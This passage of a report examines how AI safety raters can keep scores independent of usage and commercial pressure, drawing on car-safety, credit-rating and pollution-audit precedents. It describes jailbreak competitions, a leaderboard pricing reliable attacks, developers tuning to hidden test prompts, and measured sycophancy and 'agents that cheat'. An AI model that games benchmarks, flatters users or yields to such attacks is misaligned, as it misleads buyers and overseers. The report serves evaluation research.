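The last rule could hide rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, and if the minimum were higher than that, the researchers would never learn of it. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially because privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This would protect users better but make the data less useful for finding rare harms.

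The method can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The remedy is to let it answer that nothing was notable. But people outside the company can't read the conversations, so they can't easily check whether a badly worded question has produced a false alarm.

Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. These arrangements are reasonable for a pilot, and the company published the same aggregate data the researchers received. But a rater would need much more than these arrangements provide to verify a failure rate independently.

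Exposure is easier for outsiders to estimate. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares use across countries and groups of people with web-traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb, without the chatbot companies' logs. Web-traffic data misses people who use a model inside another company's product. Company reports can add some detail. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives figures by country and finds that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. But a rater who takes usage figures from a company should label them as the company's own, since nobody else can check them.

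### How car safety separates tests from deaths

Car safety raters have dealt with the same problem for decades. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars under fixed conditions and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It separately publishes driver deaths in each model per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car registered for one year). Neither sales figures nor death rates affect the crash-test ratings.

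The two measures can disagree because the death rate depends partly on who drives the car and how. In IIHS's figures for 2020 models, published in 2023, the average was 38 driver deaths per million vehicle years, but some muscle cars had rates several times as high. IIHS adjusts for drivers' age and sex, but this can't fully account for fast cars attracting people who want to drive fast. Similarly, a coding agent could do well in tests and badly in real sessions if its users routinely let it work unsupervised.

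Death rates also reveal harm that a crash test leaves out. IIHS counts the drivers of other vehicles who die in crashes with each model, and some very large pickups do badly on this measure. An AI rating should also count harm to people other than the customer, such as a pensioner who receives a scam letter written by a chatbot.

IIHS generally publishes a death rate for a car model only if the model has at least 100,000 registered vehicle years or 20 deaths. At the average death rate, a model with 100,000 vehicle years would have about four deaths and only a 2% chance of none. With a smaller sample, many ordinary cars would have no deaths by luck.

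Death rates and total deaths can rank cars differently. A car model with 2 million vehicles on the road and a rate of 40 driver deaths per million vehicles a year has about 80 driver deaths a year, while one with 200,000 vehicles and a rate of 100 has about 20. A road-safety agency might well start with the first model because more drivers die in it, but a family choosing between the two should prefer it because its rate is lower.

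AI safety raters have much weaker data than car safety raters. American authorities record nearly every fatal crash on public roads and know how many cars are registered. No one keeps an equivalent record of serious chatbot failures, and most session counts are private.

### Two figures side by side

A rater can publish a per-use safety score and an estimate of the harm across all users in the same table, as long as it doesn't add them together. For systems A and B, the table might look like this:

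| System | Dangerous failures per 10,000 sessions | Sessions per year | Estimated failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| B | 5 | 1 million | 500 |

A buyer should look mainly at the first column of figures, and a regulator with limited staff should also look at the last. If B grew to 100 million sessions, its estimated failures would rise to 50,000 a year, but its per-use score would stay the same. An invariance test should therefore apply only to the per-use score, since the annual estimate should change with usage.

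The per-use score and the annual estimate may also need different failure rates. For a fair comparison, the per-use score should come from the same task mix for every system, while the annual estimate should reflect what each system's own users do. If B's customers give it much riskier work than the test does, B might fail 8 times in 10,000 real sessions, or 800 times a year, even though its score for comparison with A remains 5.

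The annual estimate will usually be much less certain, and the rater should show this. Suppose A's failure rate could be from 0.5 to 2 per 10,000 sessions, and outsiders know only that it handles 50 million to 150 million sessions a year. The estimate would then range from 2,500 to 30,000 failures a year. That range is still useful to a regulator, because even its lower end is five times B's 500. But if the rater included it in A's safety score, a buyer might reject the safer system because so many other people use it.

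## How can scoring be built so that usage data cannot affect it?

A per-use safety score should depend only on how a system behaves in tests. If x stands for the test results and u for the usage data, the rule is

Score(x, u) = Score(x, u′) for every u and u′

where u′ is any other set of usage data. A company could then gain or lose any number of customers, and its score would stay the same until a test result changed.

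### The invariance test

To check whether usage data affects the scores, a rater saves the test results, shuffles the usage table so that systems get each other's figures, runs the scoring program again and compares the scores. Any difference shows that it does.

Suppose models A, B and C have safety results of 84, 78 and 70. The rater has announced that popularity no longer counts, but the scoring program still gives it a 10% weight left over from an earlier version.

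| Model | Safety | Popularity | Score | Popularity after shuffle | Score after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 10 | 76.6 | 90 | 84.6 |
| B | 78 | 50 | 75.2 | 10 | 71.2 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 72.0 | 50 | 68.0 |

Every score changes, so the program fails the test. The ranking happens to stay the same, so a rater who compared only ranks would miss the problem, and one who compared only letter grades could miss it too. Once the rater removes the popularity term, the scores are 84, 78 and 70 under all six possible orders of the usage figures.

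Shuffling the usage figures between models won't expose every formula that depends on them. Suppose the program adds five points for any model with more than 200 million users, and the most popular model in the table has 150 million. No shuffle will trigger the bonus, but that model will gain five points once it passes 200 million. The rater should therefore also try replacing the figures with zeros and very large numbers. A stronger safeguard is to calculate every score on a computer that holds no usage data and can't access any.

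How much the test covers depends on what the rater saves. If x contains only the final verdicts, the test checks how the program weights and adds them. To check the judging as well, the rater has to judge the saved responses again. An AI judge may give the same response different verdicts by chance, so the rater needs several runs with the original usage table for comparison. With human judges, the rater can swap the models' names on the same responses and see whether the verdicts change.

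### Designing the scoring process

Before testing starts, the rater should publish a list of everything that may enter the score, such as responses, verdicts and weights, and exclude everything else. This rules out any term for popularity and raw incident counts. Sending every system the same prompts also removes differences in task mix and the number of recorded sessions.

The rater should fix the weights before seeing any results. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Y refuses 92% and answers 96%. If the score is a weighted average of the two rates, X scores higher when refusals get more than about 79% of the weight, and Y scores higher when they get less. A rater who already knows the results can choose the weight that puts the more popular model first. To prove that the weights came first, the rater can publish a hash of the weights file.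 A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight would almost certainly change the code.

New versions of a score are harder to protect, because a rater who revises a formula has already seen how models did under the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published all the weights when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite score for ability. It also added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The published weights let readers check the arithmetic, but they would also need the same models' scores under both versions to see which models gained from the change.

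A written rule for choosing which systems to test, together with a promise to publish every result, prevents developers from testing many versions and showing only the best. Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result.

Hiding a benchmark's prompts weakens the link between a company's popularity and its scores. A company with many users has more money and data to prepare for a test, but it can't prepare as precisely for prompts it hasn't seen. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, uses hidden prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The benchmark has 12,000 official prompts and another 12,000 for practice, all drawn at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer has probably tuned it to them. MLCommons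 also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

Developers can learn about hidden prompts by taking a test repeatedly. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they can mislead people, along with 196 remedies. The researchers put the risk from unlimited test runs at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated that restricting on-demand runs would cut it to 0.24. These numbers are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers separately assessed the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies. Several of the researchers, including McGregor, had also worked on AILuminate, which does well on the risk from repeated runs.

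When the developer runs the model on its own servers, it receives even the hidden prompts. The rater can forbid training on them but can't easily check whether the developer complies, so the rater should replace some prompts in every round.

Judges, like Arena's voters, should not know which model wrote a response. The rater should also delete any sentence in which a model names itself or its maker. AI judges may also favour models from their own developer. AILuminate reduces this risk by combining the verdicts of several models. MLCommons keeps the exact combination secret so that a developer can't build the same judge into its product as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

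Raters should store usage data and test results separately, and the accounts that run the scoring program should have no access to the usage data. A log of every access lets an auditor check this. Separation matters even when the scoring formula excludes usage data, because an analyst who knows that a model has just gained ten million users might recheck its bad results more carefully than a rival's. When staff write a new test for a failure they found in conversation logs, they should pass it to the scoring team without company names or session counts. Access logs don't record what colleagues tell each other, so raters need rules for staff as well.

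Outsiders should be able to recalculate the scores. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the public could not corroborate tests that outside evaluators had run for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their own project, HELM Safety, is much more open. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page offers 36,450 of its individual responses, from 81 models on 450 prompts, so anyone can add up a model's results and check the published score. A rater that keeps its prompts hidden can instead release a table of prompt numbers and verdicts. Outsiders can then check the arithmetic, but they can't check the verdicts until the rater retires and publishes the prompts.

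Corrections can also favour large companies. Suppose two models each give unsafe responses to 10 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge flags those 10 plus 20 safe ones from each model. Both have a measured failure rate of 3%. If one company has the staff to contest its results and the rater removes its 20 false alarms, its rate falls to 1% while its rival's stays at 3%. Whenever the rater finds an error of this kind, it should recheck every model's flagged responses and record the change publicly.

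Several raters already keep public records. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* links to a changelog of new methods and results. Gray Swan's changelog entry for 2 December 2026 mentions new results, updated charts and a credit to Meta on its benchmark for agents that cheat, so readers can see that an AI developer apparently contributed to the test. MLCommons can publicly correct a company that advertises an AILuminate grade for a system whose safety features differ from those of the tested system, and can permanently ban that system from the benchmark.

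### How four raters calculate their scores

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the Index combines four public evaluations with one of its own that tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, then averages the two rates, giving refusals more weight. Neither rate includes usage data, so a score calculated this way should pass the invariance test.

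Demand could have influenced the Index earlier, when the company chose which harms to cover. The company developed a list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by 24 other organisations, including Cisco, Hugging Face and Gray Swan. The Index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that industry partners identified as most concerning, such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves deception, sycophancy, privacy and bias for later versions, mainly because the right response is often a matter of judgement or depends on context.

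The first version of the Safety Index is a sensible place to start, but it would not count sycophancy, the fault that users are most likely to reward, or dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. Gray Swan already measures both. Its November report on Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen gives rates of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

The Index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters because an attacker could do the same. A filter can change a model's rating. In the first AILuminate results, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large got a Fair by itself and a Good with a filter on its output. A business that uses an open model with a filter may therefore have a safer system than the model's Index rating indicates.

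AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, with 1,000 official prompts for each, so every hazard has equal weight in the overall grade. It measures the percentage of responses that break its rules and compares this with a reference:

relative rate = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses break the rules |
| Very Good | Relative rate of 0.5 or less |
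| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

The reference rate comes from "accessible" systems, which Ghosh and colleagues define as having fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the higher of their violation rates. If those rates are 0.8% and 1.2%, the reference is 1.2%, and a system with a 3% violation rate is at 2.5 times the reference and gets a grade of Fair.

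Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is more likely to flag safe responses than to miss unsafe ones. This also raises the reference rate, so it partly cancels out in the relative rate. No system in the first results, from late 2024, earned an Excellent. The prompts imitated users with little or moderate skill at getting past safeguards, but MLCommons has since developed a second benchmark that measures how much worse a system does under attack. It uses the same criteria with and without an attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

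AILuminate's scoring formula does not use downloads or customer counts, and it defines "accessible" by size and openness instead of popularity. But adoption does affect which systems are rated. The first round included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the companies of greatest public interest, and companies that sponsored the work could also ask to be included. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* described the results as grades for the most widely used models.

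Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports a separate rate for each benchmark. It uses private test items, the models' responses, and attacks collected in public competitions with cash prizes. In its competition of November 2026, people made 5.7 million attempts to break the tested models' safeguards, and 2.8% succeeded. Gray Swan reports the share of attempts that succeed, so a model does not look worse just because more people attacked it. Participants also don't know which model they are attacking, so a famous name should not attract the best attackers.

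Popularity could still affect the attacks themselves. If earlier competitions featured some companies' models more often, Gray Swan may have collected more attacks that work on those companies' models. Coverage is also uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra in early December 2026 and 8 for the similarly recent Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows that the company sells evaluations to AI developers. If it ever ran more tests on customers' models, demand would affect how much readers learned about each model without changing any individual rate.

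The AI Security Leaderboard, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, scores models by how many dollars an attacker would need to spend to find a reliable attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried the same collection of attacks on each model, using 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as reliable if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. They estimated that an attacker with their tools would spend $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

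The dollar figure does not depend on the number of users, but it may depend on what a developer charges for access. If so, a price cut would make the model look easier to break. But Timm and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the cost, and the ranking stayed the same.

An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the responses, and its verdicts were compared with human labels on 600 examples. People reviewed the disagreements in a blind second pass. The judge was right 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Its miss rates were similar for Google's and xAI's models, at about 25% and 23%. Few attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models succeeded, so there was little data to check whether the judge was more lenient towards OpenAI's models.

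| Rating | Main inputs | Form of the score | Where adoption or demand may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Responses to harmful and harmless requests | One weighted average | Harms that industry partners considered most concerning |
| AILuminate | Verdicts on hidden prompts, and results of small open models | Grade relative to a reference | Choice of companies by public interest or sponsorship |
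| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Responses to private tests and to attacks from competitions | Separate rates | Source of the attacks, and number of tests per model |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Verdicts on responses to a common set of attacks | Estimated cost in dollars | Choice of four "leading" providers |

### What the invariance test cannot detect

The invariance test holds the test results fixed, but demand may have influenced them before the rater saved them. If usage data affect which harms H and systems M the rater chooses, the results are really

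x = Results(H(u), M(u))

A program that calculates the score from x alone will pass the test perfectly, although a different u would have led to different tests.

This could change a grade in AILuminate by changing its reference. Suppose the two safest small models that MLCommons tests have violation rates of 0.8% and 1.2%, so the reference is 1.2%. A commercial system with a rate of 1.7% has a relative rate of about 1.4 and gets a Good. Suppose another small model has a rate of 1.0%, but MLCommons has not tested it because few people have heard of the company that makes it. Adding that model would lower the reference to 1.0%, which would raise the commercial system's relative rate to 1.7 and drop its grade to Fair. Shuffling the usage table would not reveal this effect, because the missing model has no row in the table.

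Other raters also choose which systems to rate by how widely they are used. F5 Labs, part of a security company, ranks widely used models (Mitchell, 2026, *F5 Labs unveils monthly AI model security leaderboards*). *RiskRubric.ai Introduces AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (Digital IT News) describes grades for the models that businesses most commonly deploy. This helps buyers, who mostly want to compare products they might choose, but an attacker can use an obscure model just as well.

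Developers' priorities can shape the list of harms too. FAR.AI chose weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. Timm and colleagues argue that a company whose safeguards fail in these areas probably has weak safeguards elsewhere. That seems likely, but a company could still protect its model very well against questions about nerve gas and do little about self-harm.

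Raters can reduce these problems by using a rule that doesn't mention customers to choose systems. In its first year, the UK government's AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, focused on systems that it expected to match or beat the most capable ones, with the amount of computing power used to train them as a rough guide. A system from a new company with no customers could qualify. But AISI acknowledged that it might miss other dangerous systems, and a small model trained only to help with hacking would be an obvious example.

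Random selection can include some models that a capability rule misses. Suppose 200 models are eligible and a rater can test only 40. It could test the 20 most capable and draw another 20 at random from the remaining 180. Each of the 180 would have an 11% chance of being tested in any round, and about a 38% chance of being tested at least once in four rounds, however few users it had. The rater could also use the random sample to estimate how many of the 180 would fail. If 5 of the 20 failed, the best estimate would be a quarter, though the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

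A rater could start from a broad list of harms drawn from laws, incident records and experts in several fields. It should test the most severe harms, such as biological weapons, every time, and could choose among the rest at random. The rater can also recalculate the ranking with each harm left out in turn. If removing one harm changes the top of the ranking, readers should know who put that harm on the list and why.

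Random selection is only as fair as the list it draws from, and the list will leave out any harm that nobody has thought of. Raters also have to prove that the draw was random, which they can do by publishing a numbered list of candidates beforehand and using a later public lottery result to pick the numbers.

### Proctored benchmarking

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI benchmarks like supervised exams. Models would take secret tests in the same sealed computing environment, which would log and digitally sign every input and output. Validators from several kinds of organisation would review the tests and enforce the rules. Each round, the benchmark would retire some questions from scoring and publish them.

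Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest test would be created before any of the models it examines and given to all of them at the same time. Otherwise its makers could choose questions that are easy or hard for a particular model. They give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning whose makers kept only questions that a chosen set of models had failed. This puts those models at a disadvantage compared with an equally able newcomer. If a safety rater used the best-known models to filter its prompts in this way, those models would look less safe than they are.

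PeerBench, a prototype, lets outside contributors write the tests. A contributor submits a test and a scoring program, and the system records a hash of both so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. A server then sends the questions to the registered models. At least three reviewers look at small random parts of the test, rerun the scoring to check it, and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews. Contributors and reviewers pay a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat.

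A test's weight in the final score depends on its quality and on the contributor's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

A test with a quality of 1 gets a weight of 0.7 if its contributor has no reputation, and 1.3 if the contributor's reputation is 200 or more. The formula doesn't include the number of people who use a model, so it should pass the invariance test. But a submitted test counts almost twice as much when it comes from a well-established contributor, and contributors build their reputations partly by submitting many tests.

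Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus. This makes it harder for a company to plant a few friendly reviewers, but it also discourages people from defending a test for a harm that most reviewers consider unimportant. To score safety, the platform would probably need to give each hazard a fixed share of the weight, as AILuminate does by using the same number of prompts for each.

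The prototype also falls short of a supervised exam in two ways. It queries models on outside servers, so developers may see the questions. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a company's later models could benefit from questions that an earlier one received. The prototype also prioritizes scoring models as soon as their developers ask, so models that enter at different times face different questions. The full design includes scheduled sessions in which all registered models take the same test, but developers would have to wait for their results.

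Supervised exams also cost more than a public set of prompts, because someone has to keep writing good questions and pay for secure computers. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that the US standards agency NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit could run them, funded by modest entry fees and public money. They also want to keep open practice tests so researchers can still study their models' errors. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't measure whether supervised scores predict real behaviour better than ordinary ones. A rater could test this by scoring the same models both ways and checking which scores better match the failures that later occur in real sessions.

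## Do rules that separate selling from rating work?

Hidden prompts and locked-down scoring computers can keep usage figures out of a formula, but they can't stop a sales manager from pressing a colleague to rate a customer leniently. Other industries have dealt with that problem for decades through rules about who may talk to whom, who pays the rater and who chooses the rater.

### How credit raters get paid

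A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the rating agencies' publications. The agencies then began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that sell the debt. Under this issuer-pays model, anyone can see a rating for free, but the agency depends on the issuers it grades for income. An issuer that expects a low rating can go to a rival agency.

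In the United States, the main safeguard is Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) treats payment by an issuer as a conflict of interest, but allows a credit rating agency to accept it if the agency discloses the conflict and has written policies for managing it. The rule bans some other conflicts completely. An agency may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the last financial year, and analysts may not own securities of the companies they rate.

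In 2014, the SEC banned rating agencies from mixing sales with ratings. It had proposed the ban after finding that sales employees at the three largest agencies had talked to the people who developed ratings about how rating methods affected business, Courthouse News reported. In 2013, SEC examiners also found that four smaller agencies had not separated their analytical and business divisions, according to Carrier Management (2013). Under the rule, anyone who helps determine a rating or develop the method behind it may not take part in sales or marketing, or be influenced by sales or marketing considerations. The SEC can exempt agencies too small to divide their staff, and it can suspend or revoke the registration of an agency that breaks the rule.

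A 2017 case shows how an agency can follow its own separation procedure and still break the rule. An issuer asked S&P to rate a security backed by large home loans. S&P's analysts gave the issuer encouraging preliminary feedback, then found a calculation error in it. Over five days, the sales staff who managed the relationship with the issuer repeatedly pressed the analysts to stick to the earlier feedback. They sent their messages through the compliance department, as S&P's policy required, but some of the emails still contained sales arguments. The SEC (2022) concluded that the number, urgency and content of the messages had made the sales staff participants in the rating. S&P reported itself and paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 0.1% of the roughly $3 billion in revenue its ratings business brought in that year.

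Separating selling from rating is even harder when the head of the agency does both. In June 2022 the SEC sanctioned a much smaller agency, Egan-Jones, and its founder, Sean Egan, under the same rule. The firm had also broken the 10% limit on revenue from one client. It paid a $1.7 million penalty and gave up $129,000 plus interest, and Egan paid $300,000, according to *Ratings Firm Egan Jones Sanctioned by SEC* (Gorman, 2022). The firm also had to adopt policies that keep Egan out of its ratings.

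The EU has had similar rules for credit rating agencies since 2009. Analysts may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate, and an agency may not tie their pay to the revenue it earns from those companies. Lead analysts must move to other clients after four years. A rater of AI systems could adopt these rules fairly cheaply, though one with six employees would struggle to rotate its lead analysts.

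### Whether paying issuers got better ratings

The best historical evidence comes from the 1970s, when the agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared their ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until the switch, then rose to match them. They rose only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where S&P had the most reason to please the issuer. This is strong evidence that payment affected ratings, although it doesn't show whether the old or the new ratings were more accurate.

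*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two later comparisons with similar results. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied how two teams at a single agency rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the CDOs more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the size of the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. This second result is more useful for AI raters because both teams worked for the same company and only one was close to the customer.

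Rating errors could be large. In a 2012 paper on 916 CDOs, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang found that 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals before April 2007 met only the agency's own default standard for AA, one grade lower. Payment by issuers may explain only part of this laxity.

Selling other services to the same client appears to do similar damage. In *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Baghai and Becker found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought their other services, and that those issuers defaulted more often. Both effects grew with the amount the issuer paid.

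There is much less evidence that reform helped. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Ratings fell after the law but did not become more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies may have lowered ratings to protect their reputations. The law also changed several things at once, including the agencies' legal liability, and the study's data end before the SEC banned mixing sales with ratings, so the study can't show whether that ban works.

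An AI rater under similar pressure could also rate models too harshly to protect itself. If it failed every model that gave one doubtful answer, no one could accuse it of favouring customers, but buyers would learn little about which model was safer.

The SEC examines every registered credit rating agency each year. In early 2024 its examiners were still concentrating on conflicts of interest, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024). This suggests that the rule separating selling from rating needs constant enforcement, and AI raters have no equivalent examiner.

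### The EU's rules for ESG raters

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. They resemble AI safety ratings more than credit ratings do, because raters disagree about what to measure and no event shows who was right, the way a default does for credit ratings. The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation (2024/3005) is the newest major law on separating ratings from other business.

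The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation generally bars a company from both issuing ESG ratings and selling consulting, audits or credit ratings. A company can run some other businesses alongside its ratings if it keeps them separate. The detailed rules require every provider to have separate organisational structures and working environments, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts RTS giving further clarity under the ESG Ratings Regulation* (2026).

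The law has applied since 2 July 2026, and the detailed rules on separation came into force on 17 August, backdated to 2 July. Companies that were already providing ratings on 2 January 2025 had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. The rules are a few months old, so nobody can yet tell whether they make ratings fairer.

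If a similar law covered AI, the same company could not both grade a developer's chatbot and advise the developer on how to make it safer. That would be a drawback, because people who know how to break a model often know how to fix it. The developer could still buy the advice elsewhere.

### How certifiers stay impartial

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products, from toys to electrical equipment. It allows manufacturers to pay the certifier, as they usually do, but the certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or offer its clients consultancy on them. The certifier must keep checking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances or marketing, and must let people with different interests in certification review how it handles them.

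The standard also bars anyone who took part in an evaluation from making the certifier's final decision. An AI rater could easily adopt this rule by having one team run the tests and another, with no contact with the developer, approve the rating. The rule would help if testers grow friendly with developers during weeks of joint work, but it would help less if a director who supervises both teams is worried about revenue.

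### Consumer Reports

Some raters avoid payment from manufacturers. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, takes no outside advertising. It buys the products it tests in ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. Members and donors provide most of its money, though it also earns commission when readers buy through some of the shopping links on its site.

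A rater can refuse advertising and still let customers' opinions affect its scores. Consumer Reports includes owner satisfaction in its overall score for cars, along with its own road tests, safety, and predicted reliability, which it estimates largely from surveys of members. A car that pleases its owners can gain points even though the manufacturer paid nothing. This may suit a general buying guide, but a safety rating built this way would fail an invariance test because customers' opinions could change the score.

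Independence also doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2007 Consumer Reports withdrew a report which had found that most of the infant car seats it tested performed badly. Manufacturers had no influence over the result, but the side-impact tests were meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles per hour and instead matched one at more than 70.

An AI rater could also buy anonymously, by opening ordinary accounts and testing the model that customers get. That would have exposed Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. But developers may close accounts that send thousands of requests about weapons, and the method doesn't work for a model that isn't on sale yet.

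### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that better incentives can make paid inspectors honest comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors caught cheating could lose their certificates, and none could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, but almost everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Some audits cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than it cost to collect the pollution samples.

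Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years, 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, at random, into the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying.
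- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000.

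Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors in the old system reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Honest auditors would have had no reason to find so many plants there.

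Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported more plants just below the limit than the re-checks found, so some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new system changed their incentives. Better firms joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement.

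About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, a reduction of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of this came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

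The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases. This happened in under 10% of cases for plants less than 50% over the limit, so moderate polluters risked little from an honest report.

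Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of about $7,300, but they call the calculation tentative. It relies on rough estimates of pollution damage and leaves out some of the plants' costs.

### Why no single change gets the credit

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the 80% came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the re-checks or the bonuses.

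The parts also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee can keep the money without doing the tests if no one checks the readings. Re-checks are weaker if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the tests. Each part therefore shouldn't get a quarter of the credit, and a rater who copied only one might get almost none of the benefit.

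The bonuses probably made auditors more honest. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. But every plant in the new system got the bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed with the new year could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improve accuracy. In the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at one of their plants reported more accurately.

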